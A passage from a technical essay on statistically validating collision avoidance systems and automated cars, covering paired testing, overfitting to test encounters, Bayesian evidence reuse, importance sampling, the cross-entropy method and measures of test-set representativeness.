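The study presents these ratios without confidence intervals. The gap between versions is smallest in the first row. Without TCAS, the probability of an NMAC was 0.0031 per encounter, so a plain sample of 500,000 encounters would contain about 1,550 NMACs. On average, 25.0 would remain with version 7.0 and 24.6 with version 7.1. If each version had been tested on its own random sample, chance alone would move each count by about 5, so a gap of 0.4 would be meaningless.

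Flying both versions through the same encounters removes most of that noise, because only the encounters in which exactly one version fails affect the difference. Espindle and colleagues report 11.8 × 10⁻⁹ NMACs per flight hour that happen only with version 7.0 and 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ that happen only with version 7.1. At one encounter every 61 flight hours, that is about 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, a ratio of 18 to 1. At these rates, a plain paired test would need between 6 and 7 million encounters for the gap to reach two standard errors. An unpaired test would need about 850 million for each version.

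A plain sample of 500,000 would still be too small, since it would contain on average only 0.4 encounters in which one version fails and the other doesn't. But the study oversampled dangerous encounters, so about 45% of its set was on course for an NMAC, compared with 0.3% under the model. If it oversampled the encounters that separate the versions to the same degree, it had roughly 54 in which only the old version failed and 3 in which only the new one did. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the difference probably exceeds sampling error. Confirming this would require the actual counts and weights, because a few heavily weighted encounters could dominate the result. The figures in the second row are also inconsistent, because the published rates for a pilot who ignores TCAS imply a gap of 0.36 percentage points, while the risk ratios differ by 0.24.

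A gap of 0.02 points, even if real, is small next to the effect of changing the encounter model, which a larger sample would not reduce. In an earlier study using a European model, the figure for version 7.0 was 2.0% when both pilots responded and 23.1% against an intruder without TCAS, nearly twice the American figure.

Pairing also helps to show that a change has no effect. In the same report, the team simulated 500,000 encounters with and without a change to a detail of the display logic, for seven combinations of equipment and aircraft priority, and no outcome differed. For each combination, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of 6 in a million on the share of altered outcomes among encounters drawn the same way. The seven combinations used the same encounters, so they do not count as 3.5 million independent tests. The result covers only encounters with a single intruder, whereas the display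 behaviour in question arises when an aircraft is caught between two others.

### Tuning on the encounters used for the test

All these calculations assume the controller is finished before anyone draws the test set, but in practice developers simulate, look at the failures, change the controller and simulate again. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the designers of ACAS X went through nine versions of its logic in fifteen months, adjusting the penalties from which the computer derives the table. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and set an infinite penalty for any further reversal. It assessed reversals and other alerts on more than 100,000 recorded encounters, and calculated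 risk ratios from millions of encounters sampled from the American model.

If developers repeatedly use the same set of encounters to choose between versions of a controller, they will tend to overestimate the safety of the version they choose. Suppose they test ten equally safe versions, each with a true rate of 50 NMACs in 10,000 encounters, and each version fails in different encounters. The counts will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7, so the best of the ten will typically show about 39. The developers choose that version and report a 22% improvement, which disappears on new encounters. The bias is smaller if the versions tend to fail in the same encounters, because chance then affects their counts in similar ways.

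Fixing the failed encounters directly can make the test result even more misleading. A developer could store a special instruction for each of the 50 failed encounters and record no failures on the next run, while the failure rate in new encounters stayed almost the same. The 3/n rule would then give a limit of 0.03% for a controller that still fails about 0.5% of the time. Training a neural network on the failed encounters can unintentionally have a similar effect, because it may correct those encounters and little else. This was less of a risk for ACAS X because its designers were changing general penalties, not responses to particular encounters.

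For ACAS X, the effect of reuse is also too weak to explain the main safety result. Holland and colleagues report a risk ratio of 1.48%, against 3.60% for TCAS on identical encounters. With a million plain encounters and a base rate of 0.003, the ACAS X ratio means about 44 NMACs. If the team had picked the luckiest of nine equally safe versions, the true number would be around 54, for a risk ratio of 1.8%, still half that of TCAS. A difference of a few per cent between two late versions would be much less trustworthy.

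When the encounters come from a model, developers can easily create a held-out test set. They freeze the controller, draw new encounters with a new random seed, and use them once. If the result leads them to change the controller, the set has become tuning data and they need another. They cannot generate more recorded traffic, so they have to set some aside at the start, preferably whole days or airports, because encounters from the same afternoon share weather and runways. Holland and colleagues do not mention a held-out set, though they did run ACAS X on a European encounter model as a further check. Katz and colleagues write that others in the aviation community often evaluate a new system independently before the standards committees approve it.

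Fresh encounters do not help if developers keep submitting versions until one passes. A version just above the allowed failure rate has a 5% chance of a clean result, so a developer who submits fourteen such versions, each to a new test, has about a 51% chance of getting at least one through. If ten candidates fly the final set, using a limit of 5.3/n instead of 3/n keeps the total chance of a wrong approval below 5%. A controller tuned to the encounter model's peculiarities will also keep its advantage on fresh encounters from that model, so detecting the tuning requires a different model or new recordings.

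### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Strictly, every change to the controller resets n to zero. Bayesian statistics can preserve some of the earlier evidence by treating the failure rate as uncertain and updating a prior belief about it with the test results. When a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on that prior. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for only a partial belief, such as being 80% confident that the rate is below some target, and compute the result for the least favourable prior that fits it. They call this method conservative Bayesian inference.

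If θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, then after n clean encounters the guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most p (a less demanding limit than ε) is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The worst case puts all the belief in a good controller exactly at ε and all the remaining belief just above p, where a clean test has the most trouble telling them apart. Applied to a claim of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, and a target ε ten times lower, the formula gives the following:

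| Prior confidence that the target is met | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.64 million |
| 80% | 0.87 million |
| 90% | 0.42 million |

The classical bound requires 1.5 million simulated encounters, so a weak prior does not reduce the number needed here. Bayesian confidence also differs in meaning from classical confidence, because it is the probability that the claim is true.

Tests of the old version could provide prior confidence in a new one. The closest recent calculation is for a change of surroundings. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an automated car that has driven without failure in winter and must now show its reliability in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because adverse conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. In the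 paper's numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. When 200 summer scenarios are already complete, those winter scenarios raise confidence in the car's summer reliability from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work. Their method is much harder to justify for a retrained network. An assessor can count rainy days to judge whether summer is easier for the car, but has no comparable count for a new set of network parameters. Each parameter affects the output in many states, so retraining to correct the advisory in one kind of encounter can unintentionally change it in another. Zhao and colleagues treat thorough retraining as something that may change the failure rate. They suggest that a separate safety subsystem, simple enough for conventional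 verification, could keep the overall rate steady while the learned part changes. But they add that the learned part may then fail in ways the subsystem has not had to handle before.

Testing the old and new versions on the same encounters does not reduce the number of encounters needed. The new failure rate can be no higher than the old rate plus the probability that only the new version fails. Bounding that probability at 3/n takes n encounters without such a failure, as many as testing the new version directly. In simulation, the simplest solution is to run the full test again. Reusing evidence from the old version is more valuable where each trial is expensive, as in flight and road tests.

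### The same calculation in miles

The best-known version of this arithmetic for automated cars is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016), which calculates how many miles the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety by comparison with human drivers. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes the average human driver's rate of fatal failures as 10⁻⁸ per mile. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that automated cars match this rate requires 300 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 300 years at 10,000 miles a year each. Measuring such a rate to within 20% requires nearly 10 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock give a range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim, and conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

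Crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles. In a mailing-list exchange about the study, Peter Bishop read from its graph that a million miles, or one year's driving for the same hundred cars, would be enough to show that the cars match the human crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. If the cars drove all million miles on dry motorways, the result would support a claim only about those conditions.

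Miles also fit the formula less well than simulated encounters do. Consecutive miles share a road, a driver population and the weather, so they may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* derives separate bounds for assessors who doubt independence. Manufacturers usually update the software while the miles accumulate, so the total combines miles driven by several versions of the controller. A test fleet also cannot sample dangerous situations a hundred times as often as they occur and then correct for the oversampling, as a simulation can.

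*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) still cites the "approval trap" as a reason to test on selected scenarios in simulation. This is the argument that proving superior safety by driving would take billions of test kilometres. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian methods does not by itself justify driving fewer test miles. In theory, these methods could reduce the mileage by using knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes, but the manufacturer would have to show that this knowledge applies to the new car.

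## Oversampling dangerous encounters and correcting with weights

Importance sampling combines oversampling with importance weights. It can reduce the number of simulations needed by a factor of a thousand or more, but it can also produce an estimate that looks precise and is far too low.

### Why the weighted average comes out right

The NMAC probability under the encounter model is

μ = Σ m(e) · s(e),

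where m(e) is the encounter's probability under the model and s(e) is 1 for an NMAC and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(e), the encounter's probability under the test distribution, leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ q(e) · [m(e)/q(e)] · s(e).

The fraction in brackets is the importance weight w. The right-hand side is therefore the average of w · s over encounters drawn from q. A tester who draws N encounters from q and averages w · s will get μ on average, so the estimator is unbiased.

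The division only works where q(e) is above zero. Encounters with q(e) = 0 drop out of the sum, so the expected result is below μ by the total model probability of the failures among them. Suppose μ is 10⁻⁵, and a fifth of that comes from slow overtaking encounters that the tester has excluded. As the tester runs more encounters, the estimate will converge to 8 × 10⁻⁶. Excluding harmless encounters doesn't bias the estimate, but nobody knows beforehand which ones are harmless. Owen (2018) explains in *Monte Carlo* that the safe choice is a test distribution that can produce every encounter the model can.

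The choice of q also determines the precision. The standard error is the square root of

(1/N) · [Σ m(e)² s(e) / q(e) − μ²].

The variance would be zero if the tester drew only failing encounters, in the proportions in which the model produces them. Every weight would then equal μ, and a single draw would give the answer. Constructing that distribution requires knowing every failure and its probability, which is what the tester is trying to find out. The distribution is still a useful guide, because it favours encounters that are both dangerous and reasonably likely. The main risk is that q is tiny for a failure that is fairly likely under the model, because dividing by q then makes that failure's term in the formula enormous. Owen warns that the variance can even be infinite.

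### An example with two classes of encounter

In an invented example, dangerous encounters make up 1% of traffic and end in an NMAC with probability 10⁻³. The other 99% are routine and end in an NMAC with probability 10⁻⁶. The overall NMAC rate is 0.01 × 10⁻³ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A plain sample of 100,000 encounters produces 1.1 NMACs on average, so the estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 95%.

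Stratified sampling divides the encounters into classes, called strata, and fixes how many to draw from each. The tester measures the failure rate in each class and combines the rates using the classes' shares of traffic. Here the tester draws half the encounters from each class:

| | Dangerous | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic in the model | 1% | 99% |
| Encounters drawn | 50,000 | 50,000 |
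| Weight | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 |
| Expected failures | 50 | 0.05 |
| Share of the failure rate | 91% | 9% |
| Share of the variance | 9% | 91% |

The relative standard error falls to about 42%, which a plain sample would need roughly half a million encounters to match. The routine class causes almost all the remaining uncertainty, although it contributes little to the failure rate. The best split would draw only about 24% of the encounters from the dangerous class, and would still leave the error at 38%. To do much better, the tester would have to identify the risky routine encounters and put them in a separate class.

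About 95% of such tests will contain no routine failures. If one of these tests has 50 dangerous failures, the estimate is 50 × 0.02/100,000, or 10⁻⁵. The standard error computed from that sample is only 14%, a third of the true figure, because the sample contains none of the rare, heavily weighted failures. A single routine failure would nearly triple the estimate, from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.98 × 10⁻⁵.

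The 3/n rule shows how uncertain the estimate is. With no failures in 50,000 routine encounters, the routine failure rate could still be as high as 6 × 10⁻⁵. Because routine encounters make up 99% of traffic, that would add 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate, about six times the estimate. Plain sampling would have roughly halved this limit, because it would have included almost twice as many routine encounters.

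Suppose that dangerous encounters make up 3% of real traffic but still only 1% of the model. The true rate is then 0.03 × 10⁻³ + 0.97 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, but the test uses the same weights as before, so its estimate still converges on 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. With 100 million encounters, the 95% interval would run from about 1.07 to 1.13 × 10⁻⁵, and the true rate would be nearly three times its upper end. Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake, because the weights correct for the difference between the test distribution and the model, not for the difference between the model and real traffic.

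The tester can, however, check how much such a mistake would change the estimate without running new simulations. The simulated outcomes do not depend on the traffic shares, so the tester can reweight the same runs for a different model. With a 3% share, each dangerous failure has a weight of 0.06, and the same 50 failures give an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Owen calls this kind of reweighting a what-if simulation. The tester still needs traffic data to determine which share is right.

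### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make some draws count for more than others. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals N if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single draw dominates. In the two-class test it is about 51,000 out of 100,000. That makes the weighted test look half as good as a plain one, when in fact its variance is five times smaller. The formula treats the weights as if they had nothing to do with the outcomes, as Owen points out, whereas the point of importance sampling is to give the failures small weights.

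Computing the effective size over the failures alone is more informative. Fifty dangerous failures with equal weights give an effective size of 50. Adding one routine failure lowers it to 2.3, a clear sign that the estimate depends on one encounter. But this drop appears only if the test happens to include that encounter. In the other 95% of tests, the effective size stays at about 50.

As an example, Owen estimated the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. He first made every task four times as long on average. The 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one run accounted for 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and increased the number of runs to 200,000. The estimated probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1% and a variance around 1,200 times smaller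 than plain sampling would give. The equivalent for encounters is to change only the variables that bring the aircraft together, because each additional change multiplies the weight by another ratio and spreads the weights further apart.

Testers sometimes know the weights only up to a constant factor, for instance because they have discarded implausible encounters without knowing how often the model produces them. They can then divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, but the test distribution must also cover the harmless encounters, because their weights are part of the denominator.

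### How Lincoln Laboratory redraws the miss distances

Kochenderfer and colleagues apply the method to their 2008 correlated model by changing how two of its sixteen initial variables are sampled. They draw a complete encounter from the Bayesian network, then replace its horizontal and vertical miss distances with draws from two other distributions. The horizontal distance is below 500 feet in 95% of draws, and spread evenly up to 3 nautical miles in the rest. The vertical distance follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 feet, so about 18% of draws are below 100 feet. With these changes, about 17% of the encounters end in an NMAC if nobody manoeuvres.

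The weight is the network's probability density for the two distances, given everything else in the encounter, divided by the density of the replacement distributions. The following table uses invented model densities, chosen so that roughly 0.3% of encounters would be NMACs without avoidance:

| | Close encounter | Distant encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Miss distances | 300 ft and 50 ft | 1.5 nautical miles and 850 ft |
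| Horizontal density, model ÷ test | 0.5 ÷ 11.5 = 0.043 | 0.3 ÷ 0.017 = 17.5 |
| Vertical density, model ÷ test | 0.0007 ÷ 0.0018 = 0.39 | 0.0004 ÷ 0.00037 = 1.1 |
| Weight | 0.017 | 19 |

The distant encounter has more than a thousand times the weight of the close one. That is reasonable for TCAS, the system for which Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested these distributions. TCAS only commands climbs and descents, so it hardly changes the horizontal miss distance, and nearly all the NMACs it causes or fails to prevent come from encounters where that distance is small. The wide vertical spread also includes many encounters in which the aircraft would have passed above or below each other but a bad advisory could bring them together.

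The same distributions would suit ACAS Xu less well. A turn can cause an NMAC between aircraft that would have passed a mile apart, but only 5% of draws begin with a horizontal miss distance above 500 feet. Such an NMAC would be rare in the sample and heavily weighted, like the routine failure in the two-class example. Tests of a controller that turns should draw more encounters with miss distances above 500 feet.

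Correct weights also require a formula that includes every dependency in the model. The printed formula bases the probability of the horizontal miss distance on only the altitude layer and the two airspeeds, but the parameter file in the same report also has an arrow from the vertical miss distance to the horizontal one. Anyone who programmed the formula as printed would get wrong weights wherever the two distances are linked, and a larger sample would not correct them.

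Lincoln Laboratory also uses weights when a tester wants one aircraft to be a particular type, such as a slow drone. In likelihood weighting, the tester overwrites that aircraft's variables with the drone's values and weights each result by how likely the rest of the encounter is for such an aircraft. This avoids drawing encounters until one happens to match.

An unweighted set of only dangerous encounters supports much weaker conclusions. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, trained neural networks to spot other aircraft in camera images and tested them on 1,000 straight-line encounters that would all have ended in an NMAC without avoidance. Their best training method resulted in 37% fewer NMACs than the standard one, which the abstract describes as a 37% reduction in collision risk. As with any hand-built set, the figure depends on the mix of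 geometries. The set also contained no encounters in which the aircraft would have missed each other without avoidance, so the test could not show whether a false detection ever causes an NMAC.

### The cross-entropy method

Lincoln Laboratory's engineers chose their distributions by judgement. Katz and colleagues note that selecting a suitable distribution can be difficult, and point to the cross-entropy method as a systematic way to improve one over several rounds. The method starts with a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with adjustable means, and looks for the member closest to the ideal distribution, which draws only failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* defines closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. For common families, this divergence can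 be minimised by computing weighted averages.

1. Begin with the encounter model itself as the test distribution.
2. Draw a batch of encounters, simulate them and score each one by how close it came to an NMAC.
3. If fewer than, say, 10% of the batch are NMACs, treat the worst 10% as temporary failures. Otherwise use the real definition of an NMAC.
4. Compute the weighted average of each variable over those failures, with weights m/q, and move the test distribution to be centred there.
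5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the real definition applies. Then fix the distribution, draw a fresh sample and compute the weighted estimate.

Step 3 is necessary because the first batch usually contains no NMACs, so there would be nothing to average. For example, suppose that one number describes how sharply the intruder turns towards the ownship. It follows a standard normal distribution in the model, and the controller fails whenever it exceeds 4. With large batches, the rounds go like this:

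| Round | Centre of the test distribution | Threshold for a failure | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

The true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 encounters in each round and 1,000 more for the final estimate, the method measures it with a standard error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 7 million encounters for the same precision.

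Owen suggests combining the estimates from all the rounds by weighting round k by √k, which does not depend on the results. He warns against giving the most influence to the estimates with the smallest estimated variance, because the estimated variance usually rises and falls with the estimate. A round that happened to miss the heavily weighted failures would have a low estimated failure rate and a low estimated variance, so it would have the most influence on the combined estimate.

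### Missing a whole type of failure

The method can underestimate the probability of failure when a controller fails in more than one way. Owen tested it on two independent standard normal variables. Ten rounds of 1,000 draws moved the test distribution to the right region when the event was that both variables exceeded 6. When the event was that either variable exceeded 6, the distribution moved towards only one of the two failure regions, and the estimate was about half the true probability.

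The true probability in the second case is 1.97 × 10⁻⁹. A final sample of 1,000 draws, centred on one region, would typically give an estimate of about 0.99 × 10⁻⁹, with a 95% interval from 0.83 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.15 × 10⁻⁹. The interval is narrow because it measures only the variation among failures in the region that the method found. A normal distribution can produce any value, so the condition for an unbiased estimate holds, but the typical estimate is still about half the true probability.

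An unbiased estimate of a failure rate can be too low in nearly every test, as an invented example shows. A controller fails against some sharply climbing intruders, with a total model probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶, and in some slow overtaking encounters, with a total of 6 × 10⁻⁶. Climbing failures make up half of all draws from the test distribution, but it produces overtaking failures a thousand times less often than the model does. The true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, and the estimates average exactly that over all possible tests. But a developer who runs one test of 100,000 draws will probably see about 50,000 climbing failures, no overtaking failures and an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard error below 1% of that estimate. About one such test in 1,700 will contain an overtaking failure with a weight of 1,000, which raises the estimate to about 1%, a thousand times too high.

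*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) warns of the same danger for automated vehicles, where rare failures lead to underestimates that are extremely hard to detect. According to the paper, the leading method with a correctness guarantee gives only an upper bound, and only under certain conditions. The paper's alternative trains a neural network to construct the test distribution, and it needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a relative error of 10%.

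Diagnostics can catch some of these problems. If the effective sample size is low, or one draw has a large share of the total weight, a few encounters dominate the estimate. The weights should average 1, so an average well below 1 means the test is missing some common kind of traffic. But if the missing encounters have a total probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, the average falls by only that amount, which is too little to notice.

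Repeating the search from different starting points can reveal other failure types if the tester compares the failing encounters as well as the estimates. In Owen's example, one run may end in the first region and another in the second. Both runs give nearly the same estimate because the regions are equally likely. This agreement can be falsely reassuring, but comparing the failing encounters would show that the runs had found different problems.

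A defensive mixture provides some protection by drawing a fixed share of the encounters from the encounter model itself. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so an unexpected failure can no longer multiply the estimate by thousands. But the mixture does little to help find such a failure. In the invented set, 10,000 of the 100,000 draws would come from the model, with about a 6% chance of including an overtaking failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take 500,000 plain draws, regardless of how many targeted ones the tester adds. Importance sampling reduces the number of draws needed to measure failures that someone has already located, but finding an unknown type by chance takes as many plain draws as it does in a plain test.

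Owen also suggests a mixture with a separate component for each known failure mechanism, and mentions an application to electrical grids with about 5,000 components. For a collision avoidance system, the list of mechanisms could come from engineers' experience or from a directed search such as adaptive stress testing, but the method covers only the mechanisms on the list.

### Learned traffic for automated cars

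Road tests add a further difficulty, because many vehicles act at every moment and the test distribution must cover all their decisions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose this distribution. In their simulator, the surrounding cars normally behave as in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of these cars more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car under test. The simulator records how much more likely each manoeuvre has become, and the weight of a test run is its probability under natural driving divided by its probability with the network's changes.

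The network learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting itself according to a numerical reward. The researchers derived the reward from the variance of the crash-rate estimate. Each crash incurs a penalty that grows with its weight, so the network improves by making naturally likely crashes common in the test. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost nothing in normal traffic affects whether a crash happens. The researchers therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In a simpler task, where a network only had to maximize crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

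They also found the missed-failure problem when the network generated its own training data. The network caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Their analysis showed that the data should come mostly from manoeuvres to which the network currently assigns a low probability, so they collected it with a separate, fixed policy.

The basic check used 400-metre test runs on a two-lane motorway. Plain simulation needed 190 million runs to reach a set level of precision, while simulation with the learned traffic needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer, not counting the training beforehand. The car crashed in 0.32% of the runs with learned traffic, compared with a fraction of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of the plain runs. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate, so a crash with learned traffic had an average weight of about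 1 in 20,000.

The agreement is good evidence, but the plain simulation limits its precision. At that crash rate, its 234 million runs contained about 37 crashes, so the 95% interval extends roughly a third above and below the estimated rate. The accelerated test could therefore miss a type of crash that made up 10% of the total without visibly changing the overall rate. Feng and colleagues also compared crash types, collision speeds and near misses, which makes a large omission less likely. The comparison was possible only because the simulated car crashed often enough for plain sampling to work, and the same benchmark would take 234 billion runs for a car that crashed a thousandth as often.

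A test distribution trained on one controller may also be a poor match for another. Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model in the same learned traffic without retraining, and again got an accurate estimate about a thousand times faster than plain simulation. They also drove a real automated car on two test tracks, with simulated traffic fed to its software. Across these experiments, they report speed-ups of a thousand to a hundred thousand times. Two driving models and one real car are a small sample of controllers, and a retrained network may fail in manoeuvres that the learned traffic seldom produces.

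Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the weighted crash rate has the same expected value as the rate in their simulation of natural driving. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), which also uses dense reinforcement learning, defines the crash rate by the same kind of natural-driving distribution. Feng and colleagues take their simulation to represent real-world safety because they built it entirely from driving data. If cut-ins are three times as common on the roads where the car will operate as in the simulation, the accelerated test will run a thousand times faster but its crash rate will have the same error as the simulation's.

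## What representativeness means and how it is measured

A test set is representative if it contains the same mix of situations as real operation. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) uses a neural network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs to show why the mix matters. The network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Wiesbrock puts the ratio in Germany at roughly three dogs to every four cats, so a customer there would see an accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results, but only if they knew the real ratio.

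### Representative, complete, diverse and relevant

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, lists representativeness among nine properties that a dataset should have. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) quotes the specification's requirement that "the distribution of data corresponds to the information in the environment" that the data are meant to capture, and that the data are "free of biases".

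Taken literally, "free of biases" would rule out importance sampling, which deliberately oversamples dangerous encounters. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) is more permissive and accepts some biases that orient a system towards safety. In a weighted test, the encounter set doesn't need to be representative as long as the encounter model is.

Representativeness is easy to confuse with several related properties. Suppose that 90% of a drone's encounters involve a level intruder, 9.9% a climbing one and 0.1% a slow overtaking one. A random sample of 300 encounters is representative, but it has a 74% chance of containing no overtaking. A set with 100 encounters of each kind contains all three but isn't representative, because overtaking is 333 times as common in it as in the drone's real encounters.

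The second set is complete. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes completeness as covering the whole defined range of inputs, including safety-critical scenarios. Its example of an incomplete dataset is one without night-time images for a car that will drive at night. Strict completeness requires every combination of conditions, however unlikely. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) suggests that developers could leave out combinations of negligible probability if the certification authority agrees.

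Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another. A set with 100 copies of the same climbing encounter includes climbing encounters but has no diversity among them. Relevance is whether the examples belong to the system's intended use. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) gives the example of German road signs, which are irrelevant for a car that will drive in the United Kingdom.

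The meanings of "representativeness" and "completeness" vary between fields. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* counts a suitable distribution of features as part of completeness. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) groups variety, dataset size and the balance between classes under "representativeness". But a balanced dataset, in which the classes have similar sizes, is unrepresentative whenever the real classes are unequal.

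### Which domain a test set should match

The ISO 34503 standard distinguishes two domains for automated driving. The operational design domain (ODD) consists of the conditions in which a system is designed to operate safely. The target operational domain (TOD) consists of the real conditions it may meet where it is deployed. The two may overlap only partly, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the TOD is often broader.

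An ODD is usually a set of limits, such as urban roads, no snow and speeds up to 50 kilometres per hour. Two cities within those limits can have very different amounts of rain, cycling and night-time traffic. Because the limits don't specify how often each condition occurs, a test set that supports a claim about risk has to match the TOD. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare their test scenarios with the part of the TOD that lies inside the ODD, since the system is not designed for the rest.

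This restriction also narrows the claim. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that an ODD only approximates real conditions, so a deployed system may well meet situations outside it. If one encounter in 1,000 falls outside the ODD and one in 100 of those ends in an NMAC, those encounters add 10⁻⁵ to the overall NMAC rate. That would double the risk of a system with a rate of 10⁻⁵ inside its ODD, and a test confined to the ODD would not show the increase.

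Developers can also prescribe a distribution for each variable in an ODD, as European aviation guidance anticipates. They can then check the data against these distributions, but only operational data can show whether the distributions match real traffic.

### Two measures of distance

The simplest measure of the difference between two distributions is the total variation distance (TVD). For a set of categories k, with shares p(k) in operation and q(k) in the test, it is

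d = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|.

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common. In this invented example it is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1:

| Intruder | Level | Climbing | Descending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in operation | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share in the test | 50% | 30% | 20% |

A tester could make the shares equal by replacing descending intruders with level ones in 10% of the test set. The total variation distance (TVD) is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of categories. The TVD between the shares of crossing encounters in the 2008 Lincoln Laboratory model and in the radar data is about 0.01.

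The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p(k) · ln[p(k)/q(k)]. This becomes infinite if the test has no examples of a category that occurs in operation. The JSD avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, a = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(p, a) + ½ KL(q, a).

The JSD ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69, and is 0.011 in the example above. Small differences give very small values because it grows roughly with their square. The TVD can be as large as √(2 × JSD), so a JSD of 0.00001 is compatible with a TVD of up to about 0.0045.

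### Comparing simulated flights with an assumed distribution

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) (2026) measured the representativeness of 1.97 million rows of aircraft states. The data came from earlier simulations of HCAS and VCAS, open-source neural collision avoidance systems related to ACAS X. They had no operational data for comparison, so they used expert knowledge to assume a target distribution for each variable. They then compared each variable's distribution with its target separately, using 100 bins for most variables.

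The simulated data for the relative altitude of the two aircraft filled about 90% of the bins but matched the target distribution poorly. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was a broad bell curve that extended to 2,800 feet on either side. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 1.04, and the team counts 0.5 or more as a failure. The researchers concede that the mismatch was partly due to their choice of target, because aircraft in realistic encounters tend to have small altitude differences. The simulated data may therefore be closer to real traffic than the target was.

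The result also depends on the probability assigned to empty bins, which the team set to 10⁻⁶ to keep the divergence finite. An empty bin that should contain 1% of the data then adds about 0.09, which on its own would rate as "good". With 10⁻⁹ instead, it would add 0.16 and rate as "moderate".

A standard significance test, the chi-squared test, was no help. It rejected even the time until closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly, because with nearly two million rows it detects trivial differences. The researchers therefore added Cramér's V, which measures the size of a difference regardless of the number of rows. For this comparison their formula amounts to

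V = √(Σ [q(k) − p(k)]² / p(k)),

where p is the target and q the data. They report 0.168 for relative altitude and rate it "good", although the Kullback–Leibler divergence fails it.

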